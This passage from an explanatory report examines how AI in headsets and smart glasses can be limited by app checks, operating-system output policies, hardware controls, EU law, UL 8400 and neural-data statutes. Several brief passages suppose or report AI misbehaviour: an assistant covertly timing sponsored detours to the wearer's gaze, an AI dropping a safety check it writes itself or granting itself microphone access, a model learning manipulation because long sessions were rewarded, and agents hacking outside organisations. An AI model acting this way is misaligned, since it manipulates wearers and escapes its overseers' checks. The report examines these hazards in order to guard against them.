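If the same misreading causes both failures, the check adds almost nothing, and the figure stays close to one in 10,000. The check's independence therefore matters more than its nominal accuracy. A simple program that looks up the exit number in a station plan may add more protection than a second copy of a very capable model.

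The AI's own rules are still useful because some hazards depend on meaning or motive, and a well-trained model may be the only part of the product that could detect them. An operating system can check that an arrow doesn't cover a sign, but not whether the assistant recommended a café because the café pays. An assessor should count such hazards as partly unresolved, however good the AI's rules are.

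### What an app can check

An app can limit an AI to outputs that people designed in advance, and it has facts that the operating system lacks. The railway's app can let the AI choose when to mention a lift, but use the company's records to state whether the lift works. It can also calculate the shortest safe route with an ordinary program and reject any set of arrows that would add more than, say, a minute to the journey.

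These checks need little computation and are easy to test, because they don't require the program to understand a scene. Their weakness is that the developer may profit from loosening them. If the railway takes a commission from the shops, for example, the people who set the one-minute limit gain from raising it to five. An outside assessor should be able to read the current limit and see when somebody last changed it.

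When an AI writes the whole page, as in *Generative UI*, it also writes any check inside that page and could leave the check out of the next version. The developer therefore has to run the check in a part of the app that the AI can't edit.

### Output policies in the operating system

An output policy is a rule about what an app may display, enforced outside the app. The best-known design is Arya, from the University of Washington, which Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues described in *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (2017). They were concerned with both malicious apps and buggy ones, such as a windscreen display that hides an oncoming car.

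In Arya, an app doesn't draw straight onto the display. It asks the system to create and move virtual objects, each with properties such as size, position and transparency. The system can then act on a single object without blanking the whole app. Each rule has two parts, a condition and an action. A rule for a car might work like this:

1. The condition is true if the car is moving and a virtual object lies between the driver and a pedestrian.
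2. The action makes that object transparent.

The researchers took many of their rules from existing guidance, including American advice on distracted driving, workplace safety rules on exit signs and Microsoft's advice to HoloLens developers. One rule would block some of the touch-stealing attacks between apps by stopping users from activating objects that are too transparent to see.

Rules can conflict. Suppose one rule moves a label off an exit sign and another moves it off a person's face. If the sign is beside the face, the label could jump back and forth forever. Arya avoids this by restricting what rules can do. For example, they can remove or fade an object but can't move it. If two rules set different levels of transparency, Arya uses the higher level, so the order in which it applies them doesn't matter. The restriction also limits the damage from a badly written or malicious rule,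 which can hide virtual content but can't add any.

That design favours the real view, which is normally safer in transparent glasses. It is less safe when the virtual object is a warning. For example, a rule that fades everything in front of a doorway would also fade a warning that the floor behind the door is missing. In a closed headset with no camera view, fading an object may reveal only more of the virtual scene.

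Lebeck and colleagues measured how much enforcement lowered the frame rate. The loss grew with the number of virtual objects and active rules, and they considered it acceptable for an unoptimised prototype. But they tested Arya in simulated rooms and streets, where the software already knew the position of every sign and pedestrian. The result is good evidence that a computer can apply such rules quickly, but it does not include the time needed to recognise things in a real street. Recognition can take several seconds, as it did for the overlay detector ViDDAR.

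*Adaptive Fog-Based Output Security for Augmented Reality* (Ahn, Gorlatova and colleagues, 2018) tried to avoid handwritten rules, which are laborious to write and may not fit unexpected situations. A nearby computer ran simulations in which a program learned by trial and error where to put virtual content so that it hid less of the real world. This is more flexible than Arya, because the program can move an object instead of fading it. It is also harder to inspect, because an assessor can't read a learned policy the way they can read a rule about exit signs. They have to test it on many scenes and can still miss one where it fails.

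No major headset platform seems to have adopted a general system of output policies, though current platforms do have a few fixed rules. The Vision Pro fades the virtual scene when the wearer moves too fast, and Meta's system checks that the camera view is on before it hides the boundary. These rules follow Arya's main principle that an app can make a request but the system decides whether to grant it. No one else can add a rule, so a railway or a hospital can't set one that stops visitors' headsets from covering its exit signs.

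The platform company can still change or remove any of these rules with an update. Output policies therefore protect wearers from apps and any AI inside them, but not from the platform or an AI that runs it.

### Four controls in hardware

A brightness cap is the simplest hardware limit. The circuit that powers the display would be unable to deliver more than a set amount of current, regardless of the software's instructions. This would prevent dazzling glare but not seizures, because a cap low enough to rule out flashes that count under the broadcast rules would make the display useless for most purposes. A headset that shows the room through cameras also needs a minimum brightness, because a view too dark to walk by is as dangerous as one that is too bright.

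An independent boundary sensor would measure the distance to whatever is in front of the wearer and sound its own alarm. It would not use the headset's stored outline or position estimate, so an altered outline or a tracking error could not affect it. The closest device tested is the vibrating module in *False Reality*, which detected false motion signals rather than walls and worked too slowly for someone walking.

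A distance sensor that points straight ahead won't detect a staircase going down, and some types work poorly with glass or in bright sunlight. The sensor would also go off whenever the wearer deliberately approached a table. If that happened all day, people would look for a way to disable it. The makers could reduce false alarms by having it respond only when the wearer is approaching something quickly, but it would then miss some slow collisions.

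A physical control that restores the real view can be mechanical or electronic. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 has a visor that flips up, which works even if all the software has failed. Sony's PlayStation VR2 has a button that switches to the camera view, and turning the crown on Apple's Vision Pro fades a virtual environment in or out. The button and the crown work only if software responds to them, so they offer less protection against an AI that controls the system. The wearer can also take off any headset, which requires no software but is awkward with full hands or a cable. All of these controls depend on the wearer suspecting that something is wrong.

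Withholding gaze data protects wearers even if they suspect nothing. The most secure version would connect the eye cameras to a separate chip that passes on only what the wearer selects, such as "the second button". Apple does something similar in the Vision Pro's operating system. *GAZEploit* (2024) showed that gaze data could still leak during video calls. The headset copied the wearer's eye movements onto an avatar, and researchers could work out from the avatar what the wearer was typing. Apple then stopped showing the avatar's eyes while the virtual keyboard was in use. An assessor should therefore look for every output that carries the withheld data. Even without such an output, head direction roughly indicates where the wearer is looking.

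If a maker sets a hardware limit badly, an update can't correct it. The maker could allow updates to change the limit, but then an attacker may be able to change it too.

### What happened to the recording light

The recording light on camera glasses is a useful precedent because it is a simple hardware signal that many people have had reason to defeat. Meta designed its glasses not to record when the light is covered. *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* (404 Media, 2025) reported that a hobbyist was altering pairs for customers so that they recorded without the light. Most of the glasses in the Dutch tests lacked a working safeguard of this kind.

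Buyers may not need to alter their glasses to record without a light. Dupré (2026), in *Influencers Are Promoting Cheap Dupes of Meta AI Glasses*, describes imitations that cost about $40 to $100 on TikTok Shop and are also sold through Amazon, Temu and Walmart. Some of the people promoting them for a commission present the lack of a recording light as an advantage. One told nearly half a million followers that he was recording them with "no annoying little blinking light". These are sales pitches, and Dupré says only that the glasses allegedly have no light, but the pitches show that some sellers expect customers to want glasses without one.

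A control is independent only if no software can get around it, including the software in its own components. Apple wired some older MacBooks so that the camera was not supposed to work without its light. In *iSeeYou* (2014), Brocker and Checkoway showed that altered software inside the camera could run it with the light off.

Buyers have more reason to keep a headset's brightness cap or obstacle alarm, which protects them, than the recording light on a pair of glasses, which protects bystanders and which the buyer may prefer to do without. People do still disable safety features that annoy them, though, and a player in the middle of a game may find a boundary alarm as irritating as the light. Limits built into one company's hardware also don't protect people who buy a cheaper product that may lack them.

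### The station assistant again

The railway's walking-directions assistant runs in a headset that shows the station through cameras. In the table, "deployed" means at least one product has the measure, "prototyped" means researchers have built it, and "proposed" means it is only an idea for this kind of device.

| Hazard | Limit | Place of enforcement | Status | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
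| Detour past a paying shop | Reject routes much longer than the shortest safe one | App | Proposed | Short detours; a company that raises the limit |
| False statement about a lift | Take the lift's state from the railway's records | App | Proposed | Records that are out of date |
| Label over a warning sign | Fade virtual content that covers a sign | Operating system | Prototyped | A sign that the software doesn't recognise in time |
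| Flashing panel | Check the finished picture for each eye | Operating system | Deployed for some video on other devices; proposed for whole headset scenes | The first flashes; people who react below the limits |
| Offers timed by the traveller's gaze | Withhold gaze data | Operating system | Deployed | Position still shows which offers worked |
| AI gives itself the microphone | Require the traveller's approval | Operating system | Deployed | Approval without reading the request |
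| Dazzling display | Cap the current to the display | Hardware | Proposed | Flashing below the cap |
| Collision with a pillar | Separate distance sensor and alarm | Hardware | Proposed | Glass, late warnings, fast-moving people |
| Altered view of the station | Visor that flips up | Hardware | Deployed | A traveller who suspects nothing |
| Pushy or misleading sales talk | Rules against manipulation | The AI's training | Deployed | Rules that the model doesn't follow |

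The two app checks should come first because they need no new technology and cover the errors that seem most likely. The limits in the operating-system rows depend on which headset the railway buys, and the railway can't add them later, so it should ask the platform company about them before it signs a contract.

The table omits the worst hazard in a station, the drop at the platform edge, because none of these limits deals with it well. A traveller who follows an arrow over the edge may die. A sensor that detects obstacles ahead would miss the drop, and there is no stored boundary because nobody traces one around a railway station. The app could be designed not to draw arrows near the edge, but that works only if the headset's position is accurate to within about a step.

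The railway could avoid much of the problem by choosing transparent glasses instead. With these, software can put a bright label over the platform edge but can't cleanly remove the edge from view. The traveller would also still see the platform if the display lost power. The company would have to check that the AI can't darken the lenses.

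## Laws and certification

A headset maker or a railway that adopts a limit voluntarily can drop it once it becomes expensive. A law can make the limit compulsory, and a certificate can show buyers that somebody has tested the device. The European Union now bans some manipulation by AI, North America has a safety standard for headsets, and a few laws protect brain data. None of these fully covers cases where an AI decides what the wearer sees.

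### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes it illegal to sell, put into service or use certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it reads the article. A system breaks the rule only if all of these are true:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
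2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
3. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.
4. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

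The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

*Recital 29* of the Act, which explains the purpose of the ban, names virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces only as examples of what could make manipulation easier, because they "allow for a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented". A person in a closed headset, for instance, can't check a false clock on its display against the one on the wall. The ban still applies to a headset only under the same conditions as a website.

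A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness. The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to register, sounds hidden under other sounds, and faint physical sensations. They also include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another.

The guidelines also describe a game that players control with headgear that detects brain activity. An AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. The example resembles the 2012 experiments with EEG headsets, but it fits the article awkwardly because the harm comes from the information revealed, and it isn't obvious which decision the player was manipulated into making.

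A manipulative technique exploits people's biases or weaknesses, and it can count as manipulative even if they notice it but can't resist it. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may pick up such techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them. The ban is broader in this respect than Britain's offence of sending flashing images, which requires intent. It could apply to a model that learned to keep wearers in a headset because its developers rewarded long sessions.

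A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Ordinary mistakes by generative AI may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The camera glasses that wrongly told a user an ambulance was coming would be a hard case, because they were a general-purpose product but the user was asking how to resuscitate somebody.

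**Distorted behaviour.** The distortion must be material, so a minor influence is not enough. Authorities would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group is likely to react, a test that comes from EU consumer law. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed. The subtly altered photos that slightly biased people's choices might count as a subliminal technique, but such a small effect would hardly be a material distortion.

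**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to the European Commission, bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count. An AI companion could cause significant harm if it makes people emotionally dependent, but would not if it is merely engaging. The Commission's guidelines set no minimum sum for financial harm.

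To establish a causal link between a company and a harm, authorities should ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The company is not responsible for outside causes that it could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's private life.

The harm must also result from somebody's behaviour. In its first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. By the same reasoning, the article would not cover a display that triggers a seizure or a stimulator setting that slurs a patient's speech, since both can injure people without influencing any decision.

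### A sponsored detour and a fall

Suppose a pair of AI glasses draws an arrow to a sponsor's shop. The assistant has learned from the wearer's gaze and pupils when she tends to give in, and it shows the arrow only then. She pays €5 more than she would have next door.

If the company had labelled the arrow as advertising, explained how it worked and let her switch it off, it would probably have been lawful persuasion. The hidden version closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

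It could still be hard to prove that the glasses used this technique. The company might say that the arrow appeared because the shop was nearby, and a trained model may contain no readable rule that shows otherwise. An authority would need a log of what the assistant measured and when it drew the arrow. Comparing shoppers' choices with adaptation on and off would show whether the adaptation changed their behaviour, but it would not always show how.

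Proving significant harm would be harder still, because €5 is a small loss. The number of people affected matters, but the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A million wearers could therefore lose €5 million in total without the harm clearly counting as significant.

Small losses can also add up for one person. Somebody who overpays by €5 every day loses this much in a year:

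€5 × 365 = €1,825

That could be significant for a person on a low income. But the authority would need a year of purchase records and a convincing estimate of what the person would have bought without the arrows.

EU consumer law is a more promising route. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change what consumers buy, whether or not they cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act also bans deceptive interface design on online platforms, although a shopping assistant in a pair of glasses may not count as a platform.

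If the glasses place a bright advertising panel over a step and the wearer falls and breaks a hip, the harm is clearly significant. Even if the wearer is only bruised, the condition might be met, because the article also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

The main difficulty here is deciding whether placing the panel over the step was a technique or a mistake. It was a mistake if the software misjudged the step's position, but it might count as misdirection if the AI had learned that covering the surroundings gets more attention for advertisements. The wearer couldn't tell the difference, so an investigator would need the company's records.

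It is also unclear whether the wearer made a decision. Somebody who follows a false arrow onto a staircase has made one, but somebody who trips over a hidden step arguably hasn't. The article refers to a decision, while the guidelines refer more broadly to people behaving in a way they otherwise would not have. The company could also blame the fall on haste or a wet floor, which the wearer would struggle to rebut without a record of what the glasses displayed.

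An injured person may have a better chance under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the injured person would have to prove that the glasses were defective and caused the injury, but not that there was manipulation. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

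### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from 2 August 2026. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, followed in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that it added two bans to Article 5. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

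The ban on intimate images should also cover glasses that "undress" passers-by in the wearer's view. It is much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation, because an authority can examine the image and ask about consent, without having to prove that a decision was distorted or that there was significant harm. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach users through their services.

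Other parts of the Act require disclosure. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that, since August, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. The small headset experiment on persuasion suggested that such notices may not protect people much.

The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk in most settings, and bans it at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. The duties for high-risk systems would require more than a notice, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses like emotion recognition.

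No decision against a company under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, which is a different problem. In its May review, the European Commission acknowledged a "lack of practical experience" with the bans. It also plans to monitor AI that enables dark patterns and addictive design, in case existing law doesn't protect people well enough.

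In consumer protection cases, the Italian Competition Authority investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the chatbot NOVA AI over the risk of inaccurate or misleading output. It closed all three cases after the companies made commitments, without finding that they had broken the law.

### What a UL 8400 certificate covers

UL 8400 is a North American safety standard for XR equipment, including headsets, smart glasses and simulators. It was first published in April 2023, and the current version dates from January 2025. According to UL's *Virtual Reality, Augmented Reality and Mixed Reality Technology Equipment* (2025), it covers flicker, motion sickness caused by the picture, devices that block or darken the view of the surroundings, skin reactions, heat near the eyes and physical strain. A general standard for electronics covers electric shock and fire.

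Testers use measurements to check for several of these hazards. *Visual performance standards for virtual and augmented reality* (2025) describes limits meant to reduce motion sickness, including one on the delay between a head movement and the matching change in the picture. The standard also has a short flicker test with thresholds for avoiding seizures. UL Standards & Engagement's *New Standard Helps Guide Safe Development of Virtual Reality* (2023) mentions impact tests, which check that a fall or collision doesn't expose the wearer to dangerous parts or fragments.

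The standard is less exact about wearers colliding with their surroundings. It gives guidance on assessing and reducing the risk, but no method for measuring how much of the real scene a wearer can see. It relies on protective eyewear standards for the amount of light that reaches the eye through AR lenses, and those standards don't account for the optics that XR devices typically use.

CPSC's *Task Group Meeting on Spatial Perception, of UL 8400* (2020), a log by the US regulator of consumer products, suggests why. The standard's drafters did discuss overlays that block the view or distract the wearer. Because data were limited, they were considering a risk assessment for transparent devices instead of fixed limits. They also considered relying on warnings to keep people from hitting ceiling fans. The final text may differ from what they discussed.

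The testing company UL Solutions certifies products to the UL 8400 standard. In October 2023, it announced that the Magic Leap 2, an augmented reality headset, was the first to pass (UL Solutions, 2023). In January 2024, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, added UL 8400 to the standards that its recognised laboratories can use. According to UL Solutions' *Augmented, Virtual and Mixed Reality Testing and Certification*, this addition applies to headsets in commercial settings. Certification of consumer headsets is generally voluntary, so the lack of a certificate doesn't show that a headset is dangerous.

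UL 8400 is a standard for equipment, and its published scope doesn't mention AI or the content a device displays. The flicker test covers unwanted flicker from the hardware, while a separate ISO standard covers flashes in video. The scope also excludes psychological effects, such as the "enhancement or repression of emotions". It excludes nausea too, although it covers some causes of motion sickness.

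A certified headset could therefore show something an AI has just generated, such as a false label on a medicine bottle or a flashing panel. The certificate is still useful evidence about the hardware. An assessor should ask which hardware and software versions the laboratory tested, and whether the AI was running during any of the tests.

### Neural data and mental integrity

The FDA's guidance on medical devices mostly leaves the privacy of brain recordings to other laws. The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and regulate products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Governments are expected to consider it and report on their progress, but it is not a treaty, and it binds companies only where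 a country has written it into law.

Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution. Scientific and technological development must now respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law must especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. The amendment requires legislators to write detailed rules, and people can already rely on it in court.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted Chile's constitutional amendment, sued the American company Emotiv after buying one of its EEG headsets. Emotiv stored his brain recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The ruling shows that a general constitutional right can have practical effects. But the case was about storing data, not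 influencing anyone's mind, and Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties.

At least four U.S. states have added data from the nervous system to their privacy laws. The table lists the year each state passed its law.

| State | What companies covered by the law must do | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Get consent before processing neural data | Covers only data meant for identifying people |
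| California, 2024 | Let people limit certain uses of their neural data | Leaves out data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana, 2025 | Get consent before collecting or using neural data | Leaves out physical effects of brain activity, such as pupil size |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Get consent before processing neural data | Covers only the central nervous system |

A headset assistant that adjusts its sales pitch based on the wearer's pupils would probably not be using neural data as California or Montana defines it, though other privacy rules might apply. Colorado's definition might not cover an app that uses brain signals to choose persuasive pictures but not to identify anyone.

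Consent is also a weak protection against manipulation. A wearer may agree to share brain signals so that a game works, without expecting the game to use those signals to sell things. These laws mainly control how companies handle data, so they barely address what a device may do to a person with data it obtained lawfully.

### Proposed bans and labels

Rosenberg's proposed ban on real-time persuasion loops would avoid some of the problems with Article 5(1)(a), because nobody would have to prove significant harm. He also wants virtual advertising to look different from its surroundings. In his coffeehouse example, the man would then know that the couple were an advertisement.

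The ban would be hard to enforce because an inspector can't see a feedback loop by looking at the display. A company could also wait until the next day to adjust its approach and argue that this was no longer real time. Checking which data reach the part of the system that handles sales would be easier. The inspector could confirm that that part receives no gaze, pupil or facial data, although it could still learn from where the wearer goes.

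Another objection is that a broad ban would outlaw useful products. A language tutor should notice when a student is confused, and someone trying to quit smoking may want an assistant that learns which encouragement works. The European Commission's guidelines would allow even subliminal techniques in language learning if users give free and informed consent. A narrower ban could cover only influence that a third party pays for, but it would miss companies that use such feedback loops to sell their own products.

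The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to regulation in the United States because it gives truthful advertising some protection. A government that restricts such advertising has to show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Limits on the use of data can run into the same problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing medicines.

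Courts have not settled whether an AI's output counts as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Political persuasion would be harder to restrict than advertising, because American courts give political speech stronger protection.

A law that requires a factual label such as "sponsored" is usually easier to defend than a ban. The EU already requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, and a headset's operating system could use similar marks to draw a border around virtual advertisements. Wearers might not notice a small border in a busy scene, and a bright one could cover something important.

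A label would help most when people mistake virtual objects for real ones, and less when they react to objects they already know are virtual. It also would not show wearers why an advertisement had appeared at that moment unless it included the reason, such as "shown now because you looked tired". Few sponsors would want to pay for an advertisement with that label.
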